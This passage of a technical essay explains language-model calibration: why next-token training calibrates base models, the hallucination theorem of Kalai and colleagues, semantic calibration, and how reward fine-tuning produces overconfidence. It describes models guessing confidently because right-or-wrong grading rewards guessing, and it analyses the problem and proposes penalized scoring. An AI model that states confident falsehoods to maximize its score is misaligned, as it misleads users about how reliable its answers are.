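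This removes the incentive to inflate the logits. In the doubling example, larger logits kept lowering the training loss because the network had every training answer right. If a model predicts new tokens with a confidence of 0.6 but is right only 45% of the time, training on the next batch of new text will lower its confidence.

Training on repeated text should make a model overconfident again. If a model has read the same books twenty times and can predict 70% of their tokens, but only 45% of the tokens in new books, its confidence will move towards 0.7, which is far too high for new books. The image networks of Carrell and colleagues became overconfident when they saw the same pictures repeatedly, but not when every picture was new. None of the language-model studies below varied the number of passes over the training text, so they don't test this explanation directly.

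Developers also watch the validation loss, which would reveal severe overfitting. "Once" is only approximate, because websites copy popular passages many times. This repetition matters less if new text quotes those passages equally often, since the copies are then part of the population too.

A single pass doesn't guarantee calibration on every kind of text. Nakkiran and colleagues point out that their theory requires that no easy correction remain on each test separately, not just on the training text as a whole. They find this plausible if the test resembles a reasonably large part of that text. But if exam questions supply one token in a million, a correction that lowers the loss by 0.1 on each of those tokens lowers the average loss over all tokens by only 0.0000001. Training is unlikely to find that correction unless it also helps elsewhere.

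### Evidence from multiple-choice questions

Researchers usually test calibration on multiple-choice questions, because a single token (A, B, C or D) then contains the whole answer.

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) is an early, often cited study of BERT and RoBERTa, which learn to fill in missing words. It tested them after fine-tuning them as classifiers for three language tasks. They were well calibrated on data like their fine-tuning data, and on different data their calibration error was up to 3.5 times lower than that of older models. This suggests that pretraining helps calibration, but the study didn't measure next-token prediction.

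Kadavath and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic's models, with up to 52 billion parameters, on a wide range of multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. The larger models were well calibrated when the prompt labeled the options with letters. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, so the result depended on the question's format as well as the model's knowledge.

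OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) contains the best-known calibration plot. For the base model, on part of MMLU, a collection of exam questions from 57 subjects, the points lie almost on the diagonal and the ECE is 0.007. Fine-tuning made calibration worse. The ECE covers all four options, not just the top answer, which makes the miscalibration look smaller. For example, if a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 and is right 80% of the time, the ECE for the top answer alone is 0.1. If it divides the remaining 0.1 equally between the other options, and each of those is equally likely to be right, the ECE over all four options is only 0.05.

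Newer open models show the same difference between base and fine-tuned versions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on MMLU. It ran the fine-tuned models with and without the chat format to separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of the format. The fine-tuned models were more accurate than the base models but worse calibrated.

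A base model that is well calibrated on lettered options isn't necessarily good at estimating confidence in other answers. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used base models to estimate confidence for five Qwen3 reasoning models on open-ended questions. On every model and dataset, these estimates did worse than self-consistency, which asks the same model repeatedly and counts how often its answers agree. This may be because the base models had learned to predict human text, not the output of a reasoning model.

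### Testing the probabilities on ordinary text

On ordinary text, each prediction is a list of probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and hardly any two lists are the same. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) avoids this problem by fitting corrections, much like the post-processing test. The model stays fixed, and the correction a receives only its prediction q. If c(q) is the true distribution of next tokens among cases with prediction q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the saving is

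loss(q) − loss(a(q)) = E[KL(c(q), q)] − E[KL(c(q), a(q))]

The first term on the right is the model's calibration error for cross-entropy. The second is never negative, so any reduction in loss on new text is a lower bound on the calibration error. Since a small reduction from one correction doesn't rule out a large error, the paper tries increasingly flexible corrections: a single temperature, a separate scale and offset for each token, and a small neural network. It tests them on models that read text one byte at a time, because a vocabulary of 256 makes it easier to correct the whole distribution. It fits each correction on half of the held-out sequences, scores it on the other half, and then swaps the halves.

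Calibration on human text also doesn't guarantee that a model's own writing has the right amount of variety. If next tokens really follow q whenever the model predicts q, its average loss on them is

−Σ q ln q

which is the entropy of the prediction. On human text, a calibrated model's average entropy therefore equals its loss. But when the model writes a passage, each prediction follows its own earlier tokens, and small errors can lead it into unusual text where this equality fails.

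*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) measured this failure in four families of mostly base models, ranging from 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The measured change in error with model size roughly matched the theory. The paper's exponents imply that making a model ten times larger would cut the error by about half on programming problems and about a fifth on short stories, but would not reduce it on Wikipedia passages. So a larger model can still drift as it writes, even if its next-token probabilities are well calibrated on human text.

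### A calibration gap equal to a derivative

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a much weaker kind of calibration to explain why language models state falsehoods. It treats the model as a distribution q, and the training text as a distribution p, over the same set of complete plausible responses.

Let E be the number of false responses, and let A be the set of responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. The calibration gap is

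δ = |q(A) − p(A)|

If 70% of the model's responses fall in A and 60% of real texts do, δ is 0.1. We can estimate δ by sampling from both and counting how many fall in A.

Now multiply the probability of every response in A by a number s, and divide all the probabilities by

Z(s) = s × q(A) + 1 − q(A)

so that they still add up to 1. A text in A gains ln s in log probability, and every text loses ln Z(s). The new cross-entropy is therefore

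L(s) = L(1) − p(A) ln s + ln Z(s)

and its derivative is

−p(A)/s + q(A)/Z(s)

At s = 1, Z = 1, so the derivative is q(A) − p(A), whose absolute value is δ. If δ isn't zero, a slightly larger or smaller s would lower the loss. So if a model can approximate this rescaling and its training has reached a local minimum of the population loss, δ should be small.

This is a one-parameter version of the post-processing argument, so it also shares that argument's weaknesses. In the example with 70% and 60%, the best s saves

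0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.023

That reduction in loss might be noticeable for a one-word answer, but it is only about 0.001% of the total for a 1,000-token document with a loss of 2 per token. The model would also have to adjust its first few tokens according to the probability of a response it hasn't finished. So the derivative argument is most convincing for short answers.

A small δ is also easy to achieve. A model that gives every response the same probability has δ = 0 even if it has learned nothing. Kalai and colleagues note that δ measures calibration at only one threshold, while ECE covers all of them.

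*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the revised version that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, cites the 2023 paper by Błasiok and colleagues as having shown that minimizing cross-entropy leads to calibration. That claim is a little too strong, because it is still a conjecture for ordinary neural network training.

### Why a calibrated base model makes false statements

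Suppose users ask a model for the birthdays of 1,000 people, all equally often. The training text always answers such questions correctly, but it covers only 800 of these people. The model has memorized those 800 dates and has no information about the other 200. There are 364 wrong dates for each person, so the threshold is 1/364. Here are three things the model might do:

| Response for the 200 unseen people | Wrong answers per 1,000 | δ | Cross-entropy on the 200 true dates |
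| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spread the probability over all 365 dates | 199 | 0 | 5.9 |
| Pick one date with certainty | 199 | 0.2 | Infinite |
| Say "I don't know" | 0 | 0.2 | Infinite |

A model that spreads the probability evenly gives each date 1/365, just below the threshold. Both the model and the text then have 80% of their probability in A. This spread also minimizes cross-entropy, because human text about these people would give a date. But when the model writes an answer, it draws one of the 365 dates and is nearly always wrong. Abstaining would avoid every error but would predict the text poorly.

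The general theorem compares writing valid responses with recognizing them. Take an equal mixture of real texts and randomly chosen false responses, and use the model as a classifier that accepts a response as valid if its probability is above 1/E. If there are V valid responses, then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ

The classifier can err by accepting a false response or by rejecting real text. Each false response makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture. The classifier accepts one only if the model writes it with probability above 1/E, so an accepted false response adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's. The classifier rejects real text when the model gives it a probability below the threshold. If δ is small, responses below the threshold make up almost as large a share of the model's output as of real text. Valid responses contribute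 at most V/E to the model's share, because each has probability at most 1/E, so the rest must come from false ones.

In the birthday example, the classifier rejects the true dates of the 200 unseen people. These dates make up 20% of the real texts and so 10% of the mixture. With two valid responses per person (the date and "I don't know"), the lower bound on the calibrated model's error rate is 0.2 − 2/364, or 19.5%. The actual rate is 19.9%.

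We usually don't know how many facts are missing from the training data, but we can estimate how often a new question will concern one of them. The estimate is the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. If we remove a training example at random, its fact is absent from the remaining data exactly when it appeared only once, so the singleton rate is the probability that the removed example concerns a fact not found in the rest.

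For facts with no pattern to learn, Kalai and colleagues prove that with N training examples the error rate is, with 99% probability, at least

singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where E is now the smallest number of false answers to any question. With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 wrong dates and δ = 0, this guarantees an error rate of about 8% for a million examples and 18% for 100 million. They also construct a calibrated model whose error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate, so calibration doesn't force many more errors than this. *Innovation* (2026) restates the earlier form of the result in the same spirit: under suitable assumptions, a calibrated model's rate of false statements is roughly the total probability of the facts it hasn't seen.

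### Objections to the theorem

A model that perfectly copied the training distribution would make no errors if the training text had none. Kalai and colleagues agree, but argue that learning such a copy would take an impractical amount of data. Their theorem is consistent with this, because a perfect copy would also classify nearly every response correctly.

Adding many examples of "I don't know" to the training text would not necessarily solve the problem, because the theorem already allows for such examples. A model that copies the text learns how often people abstain on a question, which may have little to do with what the model itself knows. The calibrated model that Kalai and colleagues construct abstains on an unseen fact with exactly the same probability as in the text, and otherwise guesses.

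The theory fits some kinds of false statements better than others. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce errors on arithmetic or on facts that recur often, such as references to books and articles. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. The *Nature* version attributes this to neural networks storing titles less reliably than databases do. If so, the singleton rate can't predict the total number of false statements. The evidence is better for one-off facts, and Kalai and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and Kearns as largely supporting the predicted relation.

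A language model does not have to make false statements. A program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. By the theorem, such a program must have a large δ whenever the bound would otherwise be positive.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Developers can train a base model to abstain, so Kalai and colleagues need a separate explanation for why models still guess after further training. They blame benchmark grading. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right averages 0.3 points by guessing and 0 by abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way, while the tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit for "I don't know".

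They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. With a probability r of being right, the expected score for answering is

r − (1 − r) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when r is above t. For t = 0.75, a mistake loses 3 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 75% sure.

The *Nature* version tests how such grading affects a simple method for reducing errors. The model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. These are the average scores on the 4,326 factual questions of SimpleQA:

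| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | The same with the check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy, but adopt it for all four based on the penalized score. The check also raised every model's score when a penalty of 1 applied but the question didn't mention it, so the penalty alone is enough to change the decision in this experiment. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust how often it abstains. With stated penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

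The experiment supports the claim about which methods developers would choose, but it doesn't show how much grading has contributed to false statements in practice. OpenAI's shorter account, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause false statements. Kalai and colleagues also admit that unstated penalties are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely give a confidence threshold with their questions. Searching the web doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing.

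### Calibrated about text, not truth

The *Nature* article says that aligned models "should be poorly calibrated". Calibration here refers to δ, which compares the model with its training text, so the statement does not mean that models should be overconfident. In the birthday table, the model that says "I don't know" has a δ of 0.2 and is a bad predictor of what people write, but every date it gives is correct.

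Even with plenty of data, a model that is calibrated on the next token can give a high probability to a common misconception. Suppose that 60% of texts about how many spiders people swallow in their sleep each year say eight, and the other 40% call this a myth. A calibrated base model gives the myth a probability of 0.6, and its cross-entropy on whether the next text repeats the myth is 0.67. Lowering the probability to 0.05 would be closer to the truth but would raise the loss to 1.82. Training on more text with the same proportions would not help, because the loss would still be lowest at 0.6. The annotators' labels raised the same problem, since temperature scaling matched the confidence to whatever the labels recorded.

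Text is more likely to be true in some contexts than in others. A myth might be the next claim 90% of the time after a chain email but only 5% of the time in the answer key of a biology quiz. A base model can be calibrated in both contexts while giving the myth very different probabilities. Exam questions are mostly followed by correct answers, which probably helps explain why base models do so well on MMLU and why an unusual question format can make their calibration worse.

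## From next tokens to the meaning of an answer

A language model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". These are different strings of tokens with the same meaning, and the person asking wants to know how likely the model is to say Paris in any wording. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the whole answer is a single letter. For other questions, we have to add up the probabilities of all the wordings, and calibration on the next token doesn't guarantee that the total is calibrated.

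For example, suppose a quiz has equally many history and film questions, and every answer is either Paris or Rome. The table compares a model's probabilities with the frequencies in real text:

| | History: model | History: text | Film: model | Film: text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer starts with "Paris" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Answer starts with "Rome" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
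| Answer starts with "It's" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Paris" follows "It's" | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Answer means Paris | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Every next-token prediction here is calibrated. The model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 as the first token of every answer, and 40% of answers start with "Paris" (30% for history questions and 50% for film questions). But the model's total probability for Paris is 0.10 too high on history questions and 0.10 too low on film questions.

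Nakkiran and colleagues nevertheless found in 2025 that base models are usually calibrated on the meaning of their answers. They also proposed an explanation that predicts when this calibration should fail.

### Sorting answers by meaning

Their definitions start with a function that sorts answers into groups, so that all answers to a question with the same meaning are in the same group. The probability of a meaning is then

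P(meaning) = Σ P(answer), over all answers in the group

The *semantic confidence* is the probability of the most likely group. The model is right if the reference answer belongs to that group. It is semantically calibrated if it is right on a fraction v of the questions where its semantic confidence is v.

There are far too many possible answers to add up, so we estimate these probabilities by sampling. Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia 50 times:

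| Meaning | Some of the wordings | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canberra | "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra" | 34 |
| Sydney | "Sydney", "That would be Sydney" | 13 |
| Melbourne | "Melbourne" | 3 |

The semantic confidence is 34/50 = 0.68, and the model is right. We can't tell from one question whether 0.68 was the correct confidence. We need many questions with a confidence near 0.68. If the model is calibrated, the most common answer should be right for about 68% of them.

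Fifty samples give only a rough estimate of an answer's probability. If the true probability is 0.68, the observed share will typically be off by about 0.07. Sampling also exaggerates the leading answer's share when two answers are nearly tied. If a model is evenly split between two answers, whichever appears more often will make up about 56% of 50 samples on average, which makes a calibrated model look slightly overconfident.

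The samples must also come from the model's unaltered probabilities, which means a temperature of 1. People who measure uncertainty by sampling often use a lower temperature, such as 0.5, which squares each token's probability before rescaling. If each city in the example were a single token, this would raise the probability of Canberra from 0.68 to 0.87. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) found that such fixed temperatures gave poorly calibrated semantic confidence. Fitting one temperature to held-out text helped with all seven formulas they used to compute confidence. It also worked better than fitting a separate temperature for each token, perhaps because a more flexible correction fits common filler words that carry little meaning. All three of their models had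 been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so we can't tell from these results whether base models need a correction.

### Why training on tokens might calibrate meanings

The explanation extends the idea that a miscalibrated model leaves an easy reduction in loss. Suppose that when the semantic confidence is v, the top answer is right with frequency c. We can multiply the probability of every wording of the top answer by the same number s, and then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The average cross-entropy changes by

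ln(sv + 1 − v) − c ln s

The exact wording of the reference answer doesn't matter, because the probability of every wording in a group changes by the same factor. As in the earlier calculation of the calibration gap δ, some s lowers the loss whenever v and c differ. If they are equal, s = 1 is the best choice, because the expression is convex in ln s. Nakkiran and colleagues prove more generally that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss, where s can depend on v in any way as long as ln s stays between −1 and 1.

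On the film questions, v = 0.70 and c = 0.80. The best s is 1.71, which raises the probability of Paris to 0.80 and lowers the loss by 0.026. On the history questions, the best s is 0.53, which lowers the loss by 0.034.

A language model can't apply this correction to a whole answer at once, because it writes one token at a time. Nakkiran and colleagues work out what has to happen at each step. The new probability of a token is proportional to

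old probability × (1 + (s − 1)g)

where g is the probability that the answer will end up with the top meaning if this token comes next. For the film questions, the first token changes as follows:

| First token | Old probability | g | Multiplier | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" | 0.40 | 1 | 1.71 | 0.457 |
| "It's" | 0.50 | 0.6 | 1.43 | 0.476 |
| "Rome" | 0.10 | 0 | 1 | 0.067 |

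The same rule raises the probability of "Paris" after "It's" from 0.60 to 0.72. The total for Paris is then 0.457 + 0.476 × 0.72 = 0.80, as intended.

To use this rule, the model needs s and g before it writes anything. The first-token probabilities are identical for history and film questions, but the probability of Paris should be lowered for history and raised for film. The model can make the right correction only if it can predict that it would answer Paris 85% of the time in one case and 70% in the other. It has to predict how often it would give each answer, but not which answer is right.

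The full argument has three steps, with different levels of support:

| Step | What supports it |
| --- | --- |
| If a model can predict its own answers, the correction is easy to learn | A proof that a small circuit could *represent* the correction, given g. Whether training would learn it is a conjecture |
| If a correction is easy to learn, training has already made it | An assumption, with a proof only for the best model in a slightly larger family |
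| If no correction lowers the loss, the model is semantically calibrated | A proof, in both directions |

The argument covers only the top answer. Calibrating the probabilities of all the answers together would require corrections that depend on the whole list of probabilities, and Nakkiran and colleagues think there are too many such corrections for a model to learn.

To be calibrated on both trivia and mathematics, a model might need a different correction for each, so it would also have to recognize which kind of question it has received. This is probably easy, since a trivia question looks nothing like a word problem.

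### Base models answering directly

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used four datasets of open-ended questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SimpleQA (facts chosen to be hard for earlier models), GSM8K (school word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics). Each prompt included five solved examples, which also set the style of the answer: a single word or phrase, a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, written reasoning followed by an answer.

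For each question, they drew 50 answers at temperature 1. They used simple text matching to extract the final answer from short mathematical answers and written reasoning, and another language model to extract the core answer from full sentences. On the trivia and fact questions, they also used that model to group answers that agreed, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" would count as one. They computed SmoothECE with a fixed width of 0.05 instead of the automatic one, which makes the scores easier to compare with ordinary binned ECE.

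Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either a word or a sentence. If calibration depended on the exact string, we would expect the varied wording of full sentences to make it worse. A base model's accuracy also didn't correlate with its calibration error. Accuracy served as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish their training details. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found better calibration in larger models, but here even models with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated. A small model can be calibrated even if it is usually wrong. For example, a model that gets 10% of hard questions right is calibrated if its confidence averages 0.1 and tracks its accuracy.

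Image classifiers are less consistent. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the habit of training them past the point where their test loss starts to rise.

The theory covers only training on a proper loss, and many of the versions fine-tuned on rewards or preferences were indeed miscalibrated.

### Reasoning before answering

The same base models were underconfident on mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). They were calibrated on the same datasets when they had to answer immediately, so mathematics itself did not cause the underconfidence.

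Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each step wrong 5% of the time. About 60% of its attempts then reach the right answer, and the rest end in many different wrong ones. If we sample 50 answers, the most common one will almost always be right, but it will make up only about 60% of the sample. If every problem in a test is like this, the semantic confidence is about 0.6 and the accuracy is close to 100%. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the same pattern on GSM8K, where the top answer was nearly always right but had only a small lead over the others.

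With v = 0.6 and c = 0.98, the best correction would lower the trained model's loss by 0.42 per problem, about 16 times as much as on the film questions. But to make that correction, the model would have to favour, from the first token onwards, reasoning that leads to its most common answer. It would need to predict that answer before working through the problem, and people ask models to reason step by step because models often can't do this.

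Some evidence from inside the models fits this explanation. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) discusses an earlier study that used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a value from a model's internal activations. On arithmetic problems, the probe could read the final answer 18% of the time before the model began its reasoning, compared with 95–100% for values within the reasoning. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* repeated the test and found 32% before the reasoning. This supports the explanation only indirectly, because a probe reads one value and not the whole distribution of answers the model might give.

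### Testing whether a model can predict its own answers

The theory suggests a way to predict calibration without an answer key. If we can easily train a model to state its own distribution of answers straight after the question, it should be semantically calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters:

1. They sampled 50 answers to each question from the base model and reduced each one to its final answer.
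2. They attached a rank-8 adapter to the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that learns while the original weights stay fixed, and rank 8 limits how complex its changes can be.
3. They trained the adapter to give these final answers immediately after the question, including the wrong ones.
4. On 2,000 held-out questions, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the base model's distribution of answers and the adapter's.

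The divergence is the adapter's cross-entropy minus the entropy of the base model's answers. In the Australian example, the split of 34, 13 and 3 has an entropy of 0.78, so an adapter with a cross-entropy of 0.80 would be 0.02 from a perfect prediction. For the versions that reason first, the adapter has to predict the model's final answers without working through the reasoning.

The test covered five models and three answer styles, giving 15 results. The base model was well calibrated where the divergence was low. Both the divergence and the calibration error were high for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model when it answered in full sentences.

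This agrees with the theory, but 15 results from one model family and one dataset are not much evidence. Most of the correlation could come from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, which might affect calibration for other reasons. The result for the smallest model is more informative, because that model answered directly and was still miscalibrated where its own answers were hard to predict. A stronger test would vary how predictable the answers are within a single style, for example with problems of two, four and eight steps.

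### Where the result may not apply

Measuring semantic confidence requires many sampled answers to every question, both in evaluation and in practical use. Evaluating one model in one style on 10,000 questions takes 500,000 answers. The confidence also depends on how the judge groups the answers. If the judge had put 14 of the 34 Canberra answers in a separate group, the confidence would have dropped from 0.68 to 0.40.

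The four datasets contain questions for which the usual answer in written text is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions.

The theory also doesn't cover confidence that a model states in words. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* measured the ECE of six base models on MMLU in several ways. It used the probabilities of the four letters, the probability of "true" when the prompt asks whether a given answer is correct, and a percentage written by the model:

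| Base model | Letters | "True" | Written percentage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.066 | 0.191 | 0.348 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.057 | 0.027 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.043 | 0.164 | 0.454 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.040 | 0.133 | 0.404 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 0.062 | 0.021 | 0.456 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 0.103 | 0.043 | 0.521 |

The written percentages were by far the worst for every model. This may be because pretraining teaches a base model to predict the percentage a person would write after an answer, and that percentage needn't match how often the model is right.

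### Later studies

The closest thing to a replication seems to contradict the chain-of-thought result. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 responses to science and mathematics questions, with average lengths between 286 and 2,403 tokens depending on the dataset. They drew ten responses to each prompt and used the share that agreed as the confidence. This confidence was well calibrated across model families and datasets, even after long reasoning. They say this extends the 2025 result to harder questions, and they describe the original study as limited to short answers, although that study also tested chain-of-thought.

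The disagreement has several possible explanations. Müller and colleagues left base models out of this test because those models did poorly on the long tasks, so they never tested the models that had been underconfident. For multiple-choice questions, they also asked about each option separately, which makes the confidence a share of yes-or-no judgments. Finally, they summarized the results across models with the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be high without calibration. If a model is right 80%, 90% and 100% of the time at confidences of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the correlation is perfect, but the model is underconfident by 0.4 throughout. However, they judged the reliability diagrams to be well aligned too, so the choice of summary can't explain the whole disagreement.

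*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is less encouraging about agreement between samples. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that Müller and colleagues also used, when at least 80% of a model's answers agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 50% for GPT-4.1 nano. A calibrated model would have been wrong at most 20% of the time. These models are fine-tuned too, so the result doesn't contradict the theory about base models.

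*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports a conflicting result for base models. The task is to work out what a user wants from a short message, with no solved examples in the prompt. The base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which were also in the 2025 study, had ECEs of 0.173 and 0.396. The 2026 study only approximated confidence from free text, and it did not sample answers and group them by meaning. The prompt may also matter, because without examples a base model has to infer what kind of text comes next, and the theory doesn't guarantee calibration on prompts unlike the model's training text.

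None of these later studies repeats the central test, in which base models answer open-ended questions directly and a judge groups the sampled answers by meaning. The evidence for semantic calibration in that setting covers many models, but it comes from one research group and four datasets.

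## How fine-tuning on rewards breaks calibration

Developers make chat assistants by training base models further, usually on example answers first and then on rewards. Cross-entropy is lowest when a model gives the true probabilities, but a reward for correct answers is highest when the model always gives the answer most likely to be right. A calibrated model can therefore get more reward by becoming overconfident.

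### Why a reward for correct answers isn't a proper loss

Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, and the right answer is A for 70% of them and B for the other 30%. The model answers A with probability v and B otherwise, and it receives a reward of 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong. Its average reward is

0.7v + 0.3(1 − v) = 0.3 + 0.4v

This expected reward increases linearly with v, so it is highest at v = 1. It equals one minus the expected absolute error |y − v|, which isn't a proper loss because it is lowest at v = 1 rather than at the true probability, 0.7. A calibrated model, with v = 0.7, gets an average reward of 0.58, while a model that always answers A gets 0.70.

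The slope of the average reward with respect to the logit is 0.4v(1 − v), which is positive at every finite logit. Training therefore keeps pushing the logit up, as it did in the classifier that got every training answer right. More data would have removed the problem for that classifier, but it wouldn't here, because certainty also earns the most reward on new questions.

The model's most likely answer is A both before and after this training, so its accuracy doesn't change if we always take the top answer. But if we sample one answer per question, accuracy rises from 58% to 70%. Some of the improvement developers see from reward training may be this kind of sharpening, where the model learns nothing new about the questions.

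*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about whole written solutions. It claims that without a term that rewards variety, any optimal model puts all its probability on a single correct solution. This claim is too strong. If ten different solutions are all correct, any mixture of them earns the full reward, so reward training doesn't have to reduce the variety of correct solutions. In practice, though, *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that it can leave much of the probability on single outputs.

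### The penalty for leaving the base model

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Write q₀(a) for the starting model's probability of answer a, q(a) for the new one and r(a) for the average reward. Training then maximizes

Σ q(a) r(a) − b Σ q(a) ln(q(a)/q₀(a))

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and b is the weight of the penalty. The derivative with respect to q(a) is

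r(a) − b ln(q(a)/q₀(a)) − b

The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the maximum this derivative is the same for every answer. (Otherwise we could gain by moving a little probability from one answer to another.) That makes ln(q(a)/q₀(a)) equal to r(a)/b plus a constant, and therefore

q(a) is proportional to q₀(a) × exp(r(a)/b)

Suppose the base model is calibrated on the questions above, so its probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 match the chances of being right. For b = 0.1, the ratio of the new probabilities is 0.7e⁷ to 0.3e³, or about 127 to 1. The probability of A rises to 0.992, but A is still right only 70% of the time.

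| Penalty weight b | Probability of A | Average reward | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.580 | 0.611 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.611 | 0.627 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.646 | 0.701 |
| 0.1 | 0.992 | 0.697 | 1.46 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 12.3 |

The fine-tuned model fails the post-processing test badly. With b = 0.1, moving the probability of A back to 0.7 would lower the cross-entropy from 1.46 to 0.61. It would also lower the average reward from 0.697 to 0.58, so training on the reward won't make this correction. A larger b reduces the overconfidence, but any finite b leaves some in this example.

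### Four kinds of fine-tuning

"Fine-tuning" and "post-training" can refer to several methods. People often say these harm calibration, but the argument above doesn't apply to all of them.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example answers written by people or other models. The loss is still cross-entropy, so the objective doesn't favour overconfidence. But there are far fewer examples than pretraining texts, and developers may train on them several times, which can cause the same overfitting as in image classifiers. Supervised fine-tuning may therefore also harm calibration somewhat. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, the 2026 study that compared base and fine-tuned models on exam questions, cites an analysis in which Zhu and others (2023) attributed miscalibration mainly to instruction tuning and synthetic data.

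Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts with people choosing the better of two responses. Developers train a reward model to give the chosen response a higher score R than the rejected one, by minimizing

−ln sigmoid(R(chosen) − R(rejected))

They then train the language model to produce responses that score highly, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The reward model is trained with cross-entropy loss on which of two responses people prefer, so it could be calibrated about those preferences. The calibration problem starts in the second stage, which maximizes the score.

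Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. By the formula for the optimum, each response's reward equals b ln(q/q₀) plus a constant, so we can put this expression in place of R in the loss above and train the language model on it directly. DPO therefore minimizes a proper loss, but for predicting which response people prefer, not for predicting the answer. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time and the base model gives A a probability of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the odds of A are

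(0.7/0.3) × (0.7/0.3)^(1/b)

For b = 0.1, the probability of A is then 0.9999.

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers replaces people's preferences with an automatic test, such as comparing a number with the known solution. A common algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If six of eight responses are right, each right one gets +0.58 and each wrong one gets −1.73. Training then makes the right responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely, even if the model was already calibrated, with a 75% chance of answering questions of this kind correctly. These updates stop only when the responses in a group are all right or all wrong.

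When a model has learned the answer to a training question, a confidence near 1 is correct. Ma and colleagues argue that the extreme logits behind this confidence carry over to similar questions, because a network's logits change gradually with its input while the correct answer can change abruptly. For example, if the numbers in a problem change slightly, the model may give a wrong answer with the same confidence.

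### Token probabilities before and after

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) mainly studies base models, but it also reports one of the first measurements of calibration after RLHF, from a quick experiment on versions trained to be helpful and harmless. These versions looked very miscalibrated, but dividing their logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three different evaluations.

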